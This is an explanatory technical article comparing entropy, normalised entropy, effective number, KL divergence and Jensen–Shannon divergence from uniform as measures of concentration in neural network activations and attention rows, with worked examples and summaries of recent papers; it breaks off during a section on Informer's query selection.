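# Entropy and divergence from uniform as measures of concentration in neural network activations

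## How activations become a distribution whose spread can be measured

Entropy and divergence from the uniform distribution are two closely related measures of how concentrated a set of numbers is. Researchers apply them to a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, to find out whether its activity is concentrated in a few places or spread over many. Both measures come from information theory, where they describe probability distributions. Some activations already form a distribution, but most do not, so the analyst has to convert them into one. There are several ways to do this, and they can give quite different results.

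### Neurons, activation vectors and attention rows

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes many weighted sums of them using weights learned in training, and passes each sum through a non-linear function. The unit that produces each output is called a neuron, and the output is its activation. A layer's activations, listed in order, form an activation vector. The best-known non-linear function, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero, so a ReLU neuron's activation is either zero or positive. The smoother functions used in most current language models can also output small negative values.

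Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token's vector passes through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small model in which each token's vector has 2,048 entries, or channels, and each feed-forward part has 8,192 neurons. With 16 blocks, the model has 131,072 neuron activations per token.

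The attention part consists of several parallel attention heads. For each token, a head scores every position the token can attend to. It then applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. The resulting weights are positive and sum to one. They form the head's attention row for that token and determine how much the head draws from each position. In a typical language model, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) explains that a mask sets the scores of later positions to around −10¹⁰, which makes their weights effectively zero. The nth token's row therefore has n usable entries. In vision transformers, the tokens are image patches, and each patch can usually attend to all the others.

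A single number is useful mainly because there are too many of these vectors and rows to inspect by eye. Mao and colleagues were looking for the origin of "massive activations", a few channels whose values are far larger than all others. For each of the 2,048 input channels of one feed-forward part, they calculated how much each of the 8,192 neurons would contribute to the output if that channel became very large, and scored how concentrated the contributions were. The average score was 2.908 out of a maximum of 9.011. Channel 894 stood out with a score of 9.009, with one neuron accounting for 99.98% of the total by their measure. Their separate experiments confirmed that a large value in this channel sets off the massive activations.

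### Entropy, normalised entropy, effective number and KL from uniform

An attention row is the easiest place to start, because it is a distribution already. Call its weights p₁, …, pₙ, where n is the number of visible positions. The entropy of the row, a quantity Claude Shannon introduced in 1948, is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

with the convention that 0 log 0 counts as zero. It is zero when one position holds all the weight. When all n positions hold 1/n each it equals log n, and no other distribution over n places reaches that value, a property that *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) lists among the basic ones. Natural logarithms give the result in nats and base-2 logarithms give it in bits, with one bit equal to about 0.693 nats. Authors use both and do not always mention which.

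Three other measures come straight from this one. Dividing by the maximum gives the normalised entropy, H(p)/log n, which runs from 0 (one place) to 1 (uniform). Taking the exponential, e^H(p), gives the effective number: how many equally weighted places would have the same entropy. The last is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For two distributions p and q over the same places it is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), the average log-ratio between them, weighted by p. It is never negative and is zero only if p and q coincide. KL from uniform takes q to be 1/n everywhere:

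Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / (1/n)) = Σ pᵢ log pᵢ + Σ pᵢ log n = log n − H(p)

The last step uses only the fact that the weights sum to one. Entropy therefore implicitly uses the uniform distribution as a reference. For a fixed n, ranking attention rows from highest to lowest entropy gives the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest KL divergence from uniform, so reporting both adds no evidence beyond reporting one.

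The identity appears throughout the literature under different names. *Towards a Unified Theory of MoE* (2026) derives it for how a model distributes its inputs among sub-networks called experts, and *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) derives it for a model's predictions over its vocabulary. Mao and colleagues use the term "concentration degree" for log d minus the entropy, where d is the length of the vector. This is the KL divergence from uniform, which they describe as negative entropy plus a constant. Fernández, Jiménez-Cordero and Paris (2026) give the most general version in *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov–Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons*, where the same subtraction holds for a family of entropies that includes Shannon's.

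Two related measures do not reduce to entropy. The reverse KL divergence, Σ (1/n) log((1/n)/pᵢ), becomes infinite if any weight pᵢ is zero. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares p and the uniform distribution with their average.

Take the row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), in which one of four positions receives most of the attention.

- Entropy: −0.7 log 0.7 contributes 0.250 and each of the three small weights contributes 0.230, for a total of 0.940 nats.
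- Normalised entropy: log 4 is 1.386, and 0.940/1.386 = 0.678.
- Effective number: e^0.940 = 2.56.
- KL from uniform: 1.386 − 0.940 = 0.446. The direct route gives the same: 0.7 log 2.8 + 0.3 log 0.4 = 0.721 − 0.275.

These values are probably less extreme than most people would guess for a row with 70% of its weight on one entry. The three small weights hold the other 30% but contribute almost three quarters of the entropy. Entropy is rather sensitive to a tail of small weights, and a row with a thousand entries can have a long tail.

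A single number also discards a lot of information. The row (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0) has an entropy of 0.943, practically the same as before, although it has two strong positions where the other had one. Shuffling the weights does not change the entropy, so entropy cannot distinguish attention to the neighbouring token from attention to one far away. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (Santiago Toledo and Martínez, 2026) therefore pairs normalised entropy with the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to. A head with low entropy and a short distance behaves much like a small local filter, while one with the same entropy and a long distance attends to something on the other side of the image.

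They also drop one extra token, which stands for no part of the image, from every row and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. This is reasonable for a study of spatial patterns, but it can change the score substantially. If the 0.7 in the example belonged to such a token, the rescaled row would be (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the normalised entropy would rise from 0.678 to 1. Some newer forms of attention also need rescaling because they allow negative weights, whose logarithm is undefined. *Integral Transformer* (2025) normalises the weights of such variants before computing their entropy.

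Some measures of concentration also depend on the total number of quantities, including those that are zero. Fernández and colleagues compare a case with two equal quantities and a case with sixteen, of which two are equal and the rest are zero. Entropy is log 2 = 0.693 and the effective number is 2 in both cases. KL from uniform is 0 in the first and 2.079 in the second, and normalised entropy is 1 and 0.25. Entropy and the effective number therefore reflect how many quantities are in use, while KL from uniform and normalised entropy reflect what fraction of them is in use. Fernández and colleagues want a measure of the second kind, comparable between networks of different widths, and their score for the Shannon case is 1 − H/log N, or one minus the normalised entropy.

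For attention rows, the size problem comes up at every token, since n grows as the text goes on. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) both divide entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible positions to remove the growth that comes from n alone. But this correction can make a head appear to sharpen as the text gets longer, even when its effective number stays the same. If a head always spreads its attention evenly over exactly ten tokens, its effective number stays at ten, but its normalised entropy is 0.5 when 100 positions are visible and 0.33 when 1,000 are. (For the very first token of a text, n is 1 and log n is 0, so normalised entropy is undefined.) Reporting the effective number next to the normalised entropy takes no extra work and would clear up many such cases.

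### Making a distribution out of other activations

Neuron activations can be negative and have no fixed sum. To apply any of the measures above, the analyst must first convert them to non-negative numbers that sum to one. The table applies four common methods to the activation vector (4, −2, 1, 1), for which the highest possible entropy is 1.386.

| Conversion | Resulting distribution | Entropy (nats) | Effective number |
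|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, divided by their sum | 0.500, 0.250, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.213 | 3.36 |
| Firing (1 if above zero, else 0), divided by the sum | 0.333, 0, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.099 | 3.00 |
| Squares, divided by their sum | 0.727, 0.182, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.823 | 2.28 |
| Softmax | 0.907, 0.002, 0.045, 0.045 | 0.382 | 1.46 |

One and the same vector looks nearly uniform or nearly all in one place, depending on the row of the table.

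Fernández and colleagues take the absolute values of numbers that describe how groups of neurons respond jointly to small changes in the input, then divide each by their total. Squaring the values instead gives large entries more weight, because a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 16 to 1. Mao and colleagues use squares, and their "energy distribution" gives each channel's share of the vector's squared length. Both conversions ignore sign, so the neuron with activation −2 counts as the second most active.

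The distribution can also be built from firing frequencies, which ignore the size of activations. The analyst measures how often each neuron's activation is above zero across many inputs, then divides each frequency by the sum of them all. A neuron that is barely above zero on every input therefore gets more weight than one that is very large on only a few. The table has only one input, so every frequency is 0 or 1.

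Softmax depends on the scale of the activations, while the first three conversions give the same answer if every activation doubles or halves. Halving the example to (2, −1, 0.5, 0.5) raises its softmax entropy from 0.382 to 0.950 and leaves the other three rows of the table unchanged. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (2025) describes how the softmax output approaches uniform as the scale of the inputs shrinks to zero and concentrates on a single entry as the scale grows. Softmax can even reverse a comparison between vectors. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) is as concentrated as a vector can be, and absolute values give it an entropy of 0, but softmax gives it 1.268, more than the 0.382 of (4, −2, 1, 1).

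*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) applies softmax to each layer's activations and computes the entropy in image classifiers under attack. In this kind of attack, one fixed, barely visible pattern, added to almost any picture, makes the network give an answer of the attacker's choosing. Attacked and clean pictures had similar entropy in the early layers, but attacked pictures had clearly lower entropy in the deep layers. The paper concludes that a few dominant features take over the prediction. That may well be true, but a general increase in the size of the activations would also lower softmax entropy, even if their relative sizes stayed the same, and entropy alone cannot separate the two explanations. Retraining seven networks on artificially produced low-entropy pictures reduced the attack's average success rate from 79.4% to 2.8%,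 which shows that training against low softmax entropy helps, but not whether the low entropy came from dominant features or from larger activations overall.

Choices made within a single conversion can also change the result. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish language models about 42 famous athletes and 42 invented ones and computed the entropy of the squared neuron activations at the last token of the question, before the model answered. Because a few very large activations can dominate a sum of squares, Brzezinka first capped the values at their 99th percentile. The study scored entropy by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random pair of famous and invented names in the right order, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In layer 22 of the smallest model, entropy had an AUROC of 0.946 with this cap, 0.509 with a cap at the 95th percentile,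 and 0.731 with no cap.

The best layer in that model reached between 0.890 and 0.944 whatever the clipping, which supports the broad finding that activity on familiar names differs in concentration from activity on unfamiliar ones, but not a claim about layer 22 in particular. Brzezinka reports this limitation and notes that the chosen setting was the most favourable of the four. Few papers include such a check, and any result that relies on squared activations would benefit from one.

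### What the distribution runs over

So far the places have been token positions or neurons, but they can be anything over which an analyst can divide up some activity. The same formula measures something different when the places change.

Low entropy over positions means that a head draws on few tokens. Low entropy over the neurons of a layer means that few neurons carry the layer's response to one input, and low entropy over experts means that a model sends its inputs to few of its sub-networks. One can also measure how a single neuron's activity is distributed over kinds of input, such as languages. *TopK Language Models* (2025) does something similar with groups of related words, giving a neuron a low score if it reacts strongly only to words of similar meaning and a high score if it reacts to words of many sorts. A low score means that the neuron is selective, but it doesn't measure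 how many other neurons are active at the same time.

The distribution can also be over whole layers. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four language models on specific tasks and estimated how much each layer contributed to performance. They rescaled the contributions to sum to one and computed the normalised entropy, which ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 depending on model and task. They call the important components highly localised. In a model with 16 layers, however, those two values correspond to effective numbers of about 3 and 8 layers, which range from strong concentration to fairly mild. Their results better support the claim that importance was more localised than the changes fine-tuning made to attention, which had consistently higher entropy over the same layers.

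A more abstract choice is the singular values of a matrix whose rows are the vectors of all tokens in a prompt. These values measure how far the vectors extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions the prompt uses. Rotating the coordinate axes changes the entropy over neurons but not the singular values, so a pattern can be concentrated by one measure and spread out by the other.

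Brzezinka's study applied several of these choices to the same questions about the same athletes, so the results can be compared directly. Across the four models, the best layer's AUROC for telling famous from invented names ranged from 0.896 to 0.984 for entropy over neurons, from 0.839 to 0.991 for entropy over attended positions, and from 0.673 to 0.942 for effective rank. Both entropy measures distinguished the names in every model, while effective rank worked well in one model and poorly in the other three. "Activity is more concentrated on familiar names" is therefore too loose a summary, because the result depends on what the concentration is measured over.

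(Brzezinka also reports an "effective number of active neurons" with a different formula, one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. For the row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) it gives 1.92, where the exponential of the entropy gives 2.56. Both versions are in circulation under the same name, and in what follows the term always means the second.)

### Three entropies that share a name

The entropy discussed so far is that of a distribution of activity over places inside the network. Papers on neural networks also use "entropy" for at least two other things, and the three are easy to confuse because they share the same formula.

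At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the entropy of those probabilities measures how uncertain its prediction of the next token is. This output entropy is distinct from attention entropy, which measures how widely attention is spread over tokens. Li, Wu and colleagues compared the two on 97,995 tokens of mathematical reasoning and found a weak negative correlation (−0.19), so more spread-out attention went, if anything, with less uncertain predictions. They suggest that an uncertain step in a calculation may depend on just a couple of premises, while a predictable transition may draw on many earlier tokens.

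*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) measured both in four small models answering questions from TruthfulQA, a set designed to elicit common misconceptions.

| Model | Mean output entropy | Mean attention entropy | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.124 | 1.896 | 26 |
| Qwen-1.7B | 0.374 | 1.966 | 431 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.570 | 1.809 | 360 |
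| Gemma-3-1B | 0.678 | 2.402 | 133 |

Output entropy varies more than fivefold between the models and attention entropy by about a third, and the two measures rank the models differently. Adeseye and colleagues describe DeepSeek's attention as the most concentrated, but LLaMA's average is lower in their figures. The attention entropies are hard to compare across models because they are not normalised and the texts differ greatly in length. Counting the prompt, a typical DeepSeek answer ends with about 42 visible positions and a typical Qwen answer with about 454, so the maximum entropies are 3.7 and 6.1 nats. An average of 1.9 nats would therefore indicate considerably more concentrated attention at Qwen's length than at DeepSeek's.

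*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) is a borderline case. It takes the vector at each intermediate layer, applies the model's final decoding step as if the computation had ended there, and computes the entropy of the resulting prediction. The vector comes from inside the network, but the distribution is over the vocabulary, so this is output entropy at an earlier stage. It measures how far the model has narrowed down its next token by that layer, but does not measure how many channels carry the vector.

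Entropy can also be computed for one neuron's values over a dataset. The distribution then describes how often the neuron takes each value, and its entropy measures how much the neuron varies from input to input. In *The Simpler The Better*, Quétu, Liao and Tartaglione (2024) reduce each neuron to two states, on and off, and compute the entropy of their frequencies over the training data. A score of zero means that the neuron is always on or always off. In either case its non-linear function acts as a linear one, so a layer with a low average score is a candidate for simplification. When they removed the non-linear function from 8 of 17 layers in ResNet-18, an image classifier, accuracy on a standard set of small images fell from 92.47% to 92.10%.

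The analyst has to sort finer values into bins. *Representations as Language* (2024) divides the range of each dimension into equal intervals and averages the entropies over all dimensions. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) pools up to 10,000 values from a layer over a batch of problems and sorts them into 50 bins. Such a histogram cannot replace a measure of concentration, because it can give nearly the same entropy to opposite patterns. If 10,000 activations are all equal, their distribution over neurons is uniform, but every value falls into one bin and the entropy is zero. If 9,999 are zero and one is huge, the distribution is concentrated entirely in one neuron, but nearly every value still falls into one bin and the entropy is close to zero.

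Entropies over a dataset also have to be estimated from samples, which becomes difficult as the number of possible states grows. A layer of k on/off neurons has 2ᵏ joint states, and *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) finds that a dataset the size of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, is large enough to estimate their entropy reliably only for layers of up to ten neurons. The entropy of an attention row or a converted activation vector can be calculated directly, because a single run of the network provides all its terms.

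Data from many inputs can still produce an internal pattern in the sense used here. For example, a neuron's firing frequencies in English, French and Chinese are measured over a large body of text. Dividing each frequency by their total gives a distribution of the neuron's activity over the three languages, which has low entropy if the neuron fires mostly in one of them. The entropy of the neuron's on and off states over the same text depends only on how often it fires overall, so it could be high or low whether or not the neuron favors one language.

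## Jensen-Shannon divergence from uniform, worked on four attention patterns

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) also compares an attention row with the uniform distribution. KL from uniform is a restatement of entropy, but JSD is not, so it can rank two rows differently than entropy does. JSD belongs to a class of measures that *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* (Lin, 1991) defines in terms of entropies.

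### The midpoint and what it does

To compare two distributions p and q, one first averages them place by place to get the midpoint m = (p + q)/2. The JSD is the average KL divergence of the two from that midpoint:

JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p, m) + ½ KL(q, m)

dit's *Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, a documentation page for a software library, also gives it as the entropy of the midpoint minus the average of the two entropies. With the uniform distribution as q, that is H(m) − ½H(p) − ½ log n. Two rows with the same entropy can have midpoints with different entropies, and this is where the disagreements come from.

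For the row (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) from the previous section, the midpoint with uniform is (0.475, 0.175, 0.175, 0.175). The KL divergence from the midpoint is 0.104 nats for the row and 0.107 for the uniform distribution, so the JSD from uniform, which is their average, is 0.105. The row's KL divergence from uniform was 0.446.

People usually prefer JSD to KL for four reasons. It is symmetric, so the order of the distributions does not matter. It stays finite when some weights are zero, and it has a fixed upper bound. Its square root is also a metric, so the distance between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances from a third.

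The JSD is finite and bounded because it compares p and q with their midpoint m. Each entry of m is at least half the corresponding entry of p, which *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) uses to show that the JSD is finite. The ratio pᵢ/mᵢ therefore never exceeds 2, and neither does qᵢ/mᵢ, so each KL term is at most log 2, or 0.693 nats (1 with base-2 logarithms). Fan and Tan (2026), in *On the Trade-off Between Information Loss and Generalization in Sparse Attention*, chose JSD for this reason. They compare full attention rows with copies in which most of the weights are zero, and KL can be infinite there.

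Most of these advantages matter much less when the reference is uniform. Because 1/n is never zero, KL from uniform is always finite, and it never exceeds log n. Symmetry makes little difference when one of the two distributions is always the same. So the choice between JSD and KL from uniform depends mainly on which kinds of concentration should score high.

### The highest possible score depends on n

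The JSD between an attention row over n positions and the uniform distribution is always below log 2, the general upper bound, because every position with weight in the row also has weight 1/n in the uniform distribution. The maximum JSD depends on n.

Fan and Tan's main formula makes this easy to calculate. They keep some of the positions in an attention row, set the others to zero and rescale what is left to sum to one. The JSD between the original and truncated rows depends only on the total weight that was in the discarded positions. They checked this on about 270,000 attention rows from GPT-2, and the largest difference from the formula was 0.00000015.

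Truncating a uniform row to k of its n positions gives a row with k equal weights. Writing f for the fraction k/n, the formula becomes

JSD = log 2 + (f/2) log f − ((1 + f)/2) log(1 + f)

The maximum for a given n is the case k = 1, with all the weight on one position.

| Number of positions | Highest JSD from uniform (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.380 |
| 10 | 0.526 |
| 100 | 0.665 |
| 1,000 | 0.689 |

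A raw score of 0.380 is therefore the maximum for the fourth token of a text but a middling score for the thousandth. The usual remedy is to divide the score by its maximum. *Statistical permutation quantifiers in the classical transition of conservative-dissipative systems* (2024), a physics paper, gives a formula for that maximum in terms of the number of places, and the formula produces the same values as the table.

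Rescaling matters mostly for short rows, since the maximum hardly changes beyond a few hundred positions. It also changes what the score measures, from the fraction of positions in use to how close the row is to the most concentrated row possible at its length. The raw JSD depends only on the fraction k/n, so it is 0.526 both for one position out of ten and for a hundred out of 1,000. After rescaling, these rows score 1 and 0.763.

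### Four rows over 1,000 positions

This section compares four attention rows, each over 1,000 visible positions. The first puts all its weight on one position, the second splits its weight equally among ten, and the third among a hundred. The fourth, called "half-and-half", puts half its weight on one position and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining 999. Percentages in brackets are shares of the maximum for 1,000 positions.

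| Row | Effective number | KL from uniform (nats) | JSD from uniform (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 1 | 6.91 (100%) | 0.689 (100%) |
| Ten positions | 10 | 4.61 (67%) | 0.665 (97%) |
| A hundred positions | 100 | 2.30 (33%) | 0.526 (76%) |
| Half-and-half | 63 | 2.76 (40%) | 0.212 (31%) |

JSD barely separates attention on one position from attention on ten. It falls by 3.5% between those rows, while KL from uniform falls by a third. Rescaling does not help, because it divides both JSD scores by the same number. In long texts, JSD from uniform is therefore a poor choice for telling whether a head attends to exactly one token or a handful.

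The half-and-half row is somewhat more concentrated than the hundred-position row by KL, but far less concentrated by JSD.

The dit page describes a guessing game that explains both results. Someone tosses a coin to choose between the attention row and the uniform distribution, draws one position from the chosen distribution and reveals only the position. The JSD is the average information that this position gives about which distribution it came from. The uncertainty in a coin toss is log 2, so the JSD can't be higher.

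With the one-position row, the best guess is wrong only when the uniform distribution happens to produce the favoured position, which is 0.05% of the time. With ten positions the error rate is 0.5%, and with a hundred it is 5%. All three are fairly easy to tell from uniform, and there is little information left to gain between an error rate of 0.5% and one of 0.05%. With the half-and-half row the error rate is 25%, because half of its draws come from the 999 weak positions and look more like draws from the uniform distribution. (Lin proved bounds that connect this class of measures to such error rates.)

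The contributions of individual positions show the same contrast. In the half-and-half row, the strong position has 500 times its uniform share. KL multiplies its weight of 0.5 by log 500 to get 3.11, and the 999 weak positions contribute −0.35, for a total of 2.76. In the hundred-position row, each nonzero weight is only ten times its uniform share, so KL is log 10, or 2.30.

JSD compares each weight with the midpoint between that weight and its uniform share, so the log-ratio cannot exceed 0.693. A weight at ten times its uniform share already has a log-ratio of 0.598, and one at 500 times has 0.691, so the height of a peak has little effect on JSD. Empty positions have a large effect. The 900 in the hundred-position row contribute 0.312 of its 0.526, while the 999 weak but nonempty positions in the half-and-half row contribute just 0.042.

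Both rankings are valid. They differ because KL from uniform is more sensitive to the size of the largest attention weights, while JSD from uniform is more sensitive to how much of the row has almost no weight.

### When the measures have to agree

Such a disagreement is impossible when one distribution majorises the other. A distribution p majorises q if a series of steps leads from p to q, where each step moves some weight from a heavier place to a lighter one, by less than the difference between them. Each step makes the distribution more even by any reasonable standard. Equivalently, p majorises q if, for every k, the k heaviest places of p hold at least as much weight as the k heaviest places of q.

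Both KL and JSD from uniform fall with each step that evens out a row, so they rank two rows the same way whenever one majorises the other. The one-position row majorises the ten-position row, which majorises the hundred-position row, so both measures put the three in the same order.

The half-and-half row and the hundred-position row fail the test in both directions. The heaviest position holds 50% of the weight in the half-and-half row and 1% in the hundred-position row, while the heaviest hundred hold 55% and 100%. When we add up the weight from the heaviest position down, the half-and-half row has the larger total for up to 52 positions and the smaller total from 53 on. Evening out alone therefore can't turn either row into the other, and a measure can rank them either way. Measures can still agree about such a pair. The half-and-half row and the ten-position row also fail the test, but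 KL and JSD both rank the ten-position row as more concentrated.

A third measure, one divided by the sum of the squared weights, gives a third order. Brzezinka used this formula for the effective number of active neurons. Its values are 1, 10 and 100 for the first three rows and 4.0 for the half-and-half row. Half-and-half therefore comes out as more concentrated than the ten-position row, because the 999 small weights add almost nothing to the sum once they are squared.

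KL and JSD both respect majorisation because each is 1/n times a sum, over places, of a convex function (one that curves upwards) of r = npᵢ, the weight relative to its uniform share. The function is r log r for KL and ½[r log r − (1 + r) log((1 + r)/2)] for JSD. Their second derivatives are 1/r and 1/(2r(1 + r)), so the JSD curve is flatter by a factor of 2(1 + r). Near the uniform share, where r is about 1, that factor is about 4, so for nearly uniform rows JSD is close to a quarter of KL and the two measures are almost interchangeable. At a hundred times the uniform share the factor is about 200, so JSD hardly distinguishes one kind of tall peak from another.

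Some distances from uniform do not follow majorisation. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?*, use one for attention rows. To compute it, they take the logarithm of every weight, subtract the average of the logarithms and take the length of the resulting vector. The row (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) scores 4.91. Evening out its first two weights gives (0.4995, 0.4995, 0.001), which scores 5.07 and so lies farther from uniform. Papamichalis and Ruane acknowledge that the distance does not follow majorisation and say that it measures the dispersion of log-ratios. It has other advantages for their purpose, but a high value doesn't mean that few positions hold most of the weight.

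When majorisation can't order two rows, it is probably best to report part of the running total itself. Fan and Tan report that, with 1,024 visible positions, the 32 heaviest held about 80% of GPT-2's attention on average, compared with 3% in a uniform row. Two or three such figures, such as the shares held by the top one, ten and hundred positions, would show which of the patterns in the table a head resembles.

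### The case for uniform as the reference

So far, we have used the uniform distribution as the zero point. The simplest argument for this choice is symmetry. If the position labels carry no information, relabelling the positions should not change the reference distribution, and only the uniform distribution stays the same under every relabelling.

The uniform distribution also has the highest entropy. In terms of majorisation, every distribution can reach uniform by evening out, and uniform cannot become more even. A concentration measure that respects majorisation therefore has its lowest value at uniform, so distance from uniform can sensibly stand for concentration. With any other reference, a row could score high because it was more even than the reference.

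The uniform distribution is also a practical reference because it requires no estimation and stays the same across datasets as long as the number of places is fixed. A reference taken from data has sampling error and changes with the choice of data.

Using the uniform distribution as the reference assumes that the positions are interchangeable before anyone looks at the activations. The maximum-entropy argument gives the uniform distribution only if the sole known constraint is that the weights sum to one. If the analyst also knows the average distance back that a head attends, the maximum-entropy distribution with that average generally has weights that shrink or grow by a constant factor from each position to the next.

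Token positions in trained language models are clearly not interchangeable. Papamichalis and Ruane measured how much attention the first token received within a window of 64 positions, and in Llama-3.2-1B it was 84% on average. They give two made-up rows that show how much this can matter. The first entry in each is the first token:

- P = (0.95, 0.025, 0.025), with an entropy of 0.233
- Q = (0.5, 0.4995, 0.0005), with an entropy of 0.697

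P is more concentrated than Q by both entropy and JSD from uniform, which is 0.235 for P and 0.131 for Q. Dropping the first token and rescaling the remaining weights reverses the order on both measures. P becomes exactly uniform, with a JSD of 0, while Q has nearly all its weight on one position and a JSD of 0.212, close to the maximum of 0.216 for two positions.

Comparisons between heads are just as fragile. Papamichalis and Ruane took ten pretrained models, drew 50,000 sets of three heads from each and asked which of two heads was more similar to the third. Under JSD, 17% to 44% of the answers changed when they dropped the first token (or, in a vision transformer, the extra non-image token). These percentages are not error rates for JSD from uniform, because the test measured JSD between heads, but they show that a single special position can determine which head counts as more similar.

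The same problem arises with distributions other than attention. If a dataset has far more English than Chinese, a neuron that fires equally often per word in both will have most of its raw firings in English. The analyst can correct the counts first, as with the firing frequencies in the previous section, or replace the uniform reference, as *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) does by measuring an expert's JSD from its layer's base rate.

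### Who uses JSD from uniform

Research on neural networks often uses JSD, but mostly to compare two distributions that both come from a model. *DeferKV* (2026) compares attention rows at different points of a text with a reference row. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the layer whose attention differs most from the final layer's. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) compares a model's next-token predictions after an intervention on its attention heads with those from an unaltered run in which the model reasons step by step.

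JSD from uniform seems to be rarely used directly as a score for attention or activations. Normalised entropy and KL from uniform are much more common. For example, *Binary Sparse Codes* (2026) studies codes in which exactly 16 of 1,024 units are active for each input, and computes the normalised entropy of the units' shares of total activity across a dataset. One code scored 0.998, so it used its units almost equally over 1,000 inputs, although only 16 were active at a time.

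The clearest direct uses of the JSD from uniform are in the study of signals over time, including brain recordings. *Efficiency characterization of a large neuronal network* (2013) and *A statistical complexity measure can differentiate Go/NoGo trials during a visual-motor task* (2025) both compute statistical complexity, which is the JSD from uniform divided by its maximum and multiplied by the normalised entropy. It is zero for a uniform distribution, because the JSD is zero, and also when everything is in one place, because the entropy is zero. Statistical complexity therefore does not measure concentration, although the JSD does. Of the four attention rows above, the one-position row would score 0 and the hundred-position row 0.51.

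*Beyond Entropy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes close to using JSD from uniform in training language models, and it shows why a different reference can be more useful. The paper studies training in which a model writes several answers to a problem and a program rewards the correct ones. Feng and colleagues want to train only on the tokens where the solution could branch. Other methods pick the tokens with the highest output entropy, but Feng and colleagues object that very different predictions can have the same entropy.

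They first describe the information in a prediction as its KL divergence from the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. This alone would not answer their objection, because two predictions with the same entropy also have the same KL divergence from uniform. JSD from uniform would hardly help either, because with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a prediction with all its probability on one token scores 0.693, and one split evenly between a hundred tokens scores 0.690.

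The score they actually use is the JSD between the prediction at one point in an answer and the average prediction at the same point across the group of answers to that problem, rather than the JSD from uniform. They train only on the tokens with the top 10% of scores. About half of these tokens had high entropy and half had low entropy, so the score measures something other than uncertainty.

With the method, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters had an average 36.5% chance of producing at least one correct answer in four attempts across seven benchmarks. The average was 31.9% after standard training on all tokens and 31.0% with a method that selects high-entropy tokens.

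It is less clear that the gain comes from the selected tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, training on the top 10% of tokens gave 66.2% correct on the first attempt, compared with 60.6% for the other 90% and 57.5% for all tokens. With four attempts, the top 10% and the other 90% were nearly equal, at 85.3% and 85.1%. Feng and colleagues also changed the divergence and the reference together. A run with KL from the same group average would show whether the gain comes from the JSD or from no longer using uniform as the reference.

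## Informer: picking queries by their distance from uniform attention

The arguments for a uniform reference have so far rested on symmetry and maximum entropy. A more practical argument is that when a head attends uniformly, its output is a plain average, which the model can compute without working out the attention row. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used this in *Informer*, a transformer that forecasts long time series, to reduce the computation needed to predict quantities such as electricity consumption up to 40 days ahead.

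### Why uniform attention needs no exact calculation

An attention head computes three vectors for each position: a query, a key and a value. For a query q, the score of position j is sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d, where kⱼ is that position's key and d is the dimension of the vectors. Softmax turns the scores into an attention row p, and the head's output is Σ pⱼvⱼ, the average of the value vectors weighted by attention. With n positions, each head has n queries and n keys, so it computes n² scores, or 518,400 for 720 hourly readings.

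If every pⱼ is 1/n, the output is the unweighted mean of the values. This mean is the same for every query, so the head can compute it once and reuse it. Only queries whose attention is far from uniform need the full calculation. Zhou and colleagues expected these to be a minority, because a few query–key pairs accounted for most of the attention in two heads of an ordinary transformer.

This argument uses uniform attention as the reference because it is the one pattern whose output is already known. The argument doesn't require token positions to be interchangeable, and it would work equally well if no trained head came close to uniform attention by default.

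### The two directions of KL

KL from uniform, as defined earlier, is KL(p, uniform), or log n minus the entropy. Zhou and colleagues use the opposite order:

KL(uniform, p) = Σ (1/n) log((1/n)/pⱼ) = −log n − (1/n) Σ log pⱼ

Softmax makes log pⱼ equal to sⱼ − log Σ e^sₗ, where the sum runs over all positions. Substituting this gives

KL(uniform, p) = log Σ e^sⱼ − (1/n) Σ sⱼ − log n

The first term, the log-sum-exp, is a smooth approximation of the maximum score, and the second is the mean score. Informer drops log n, which is the same for every query, and ranks the queries by the first term minus the second.

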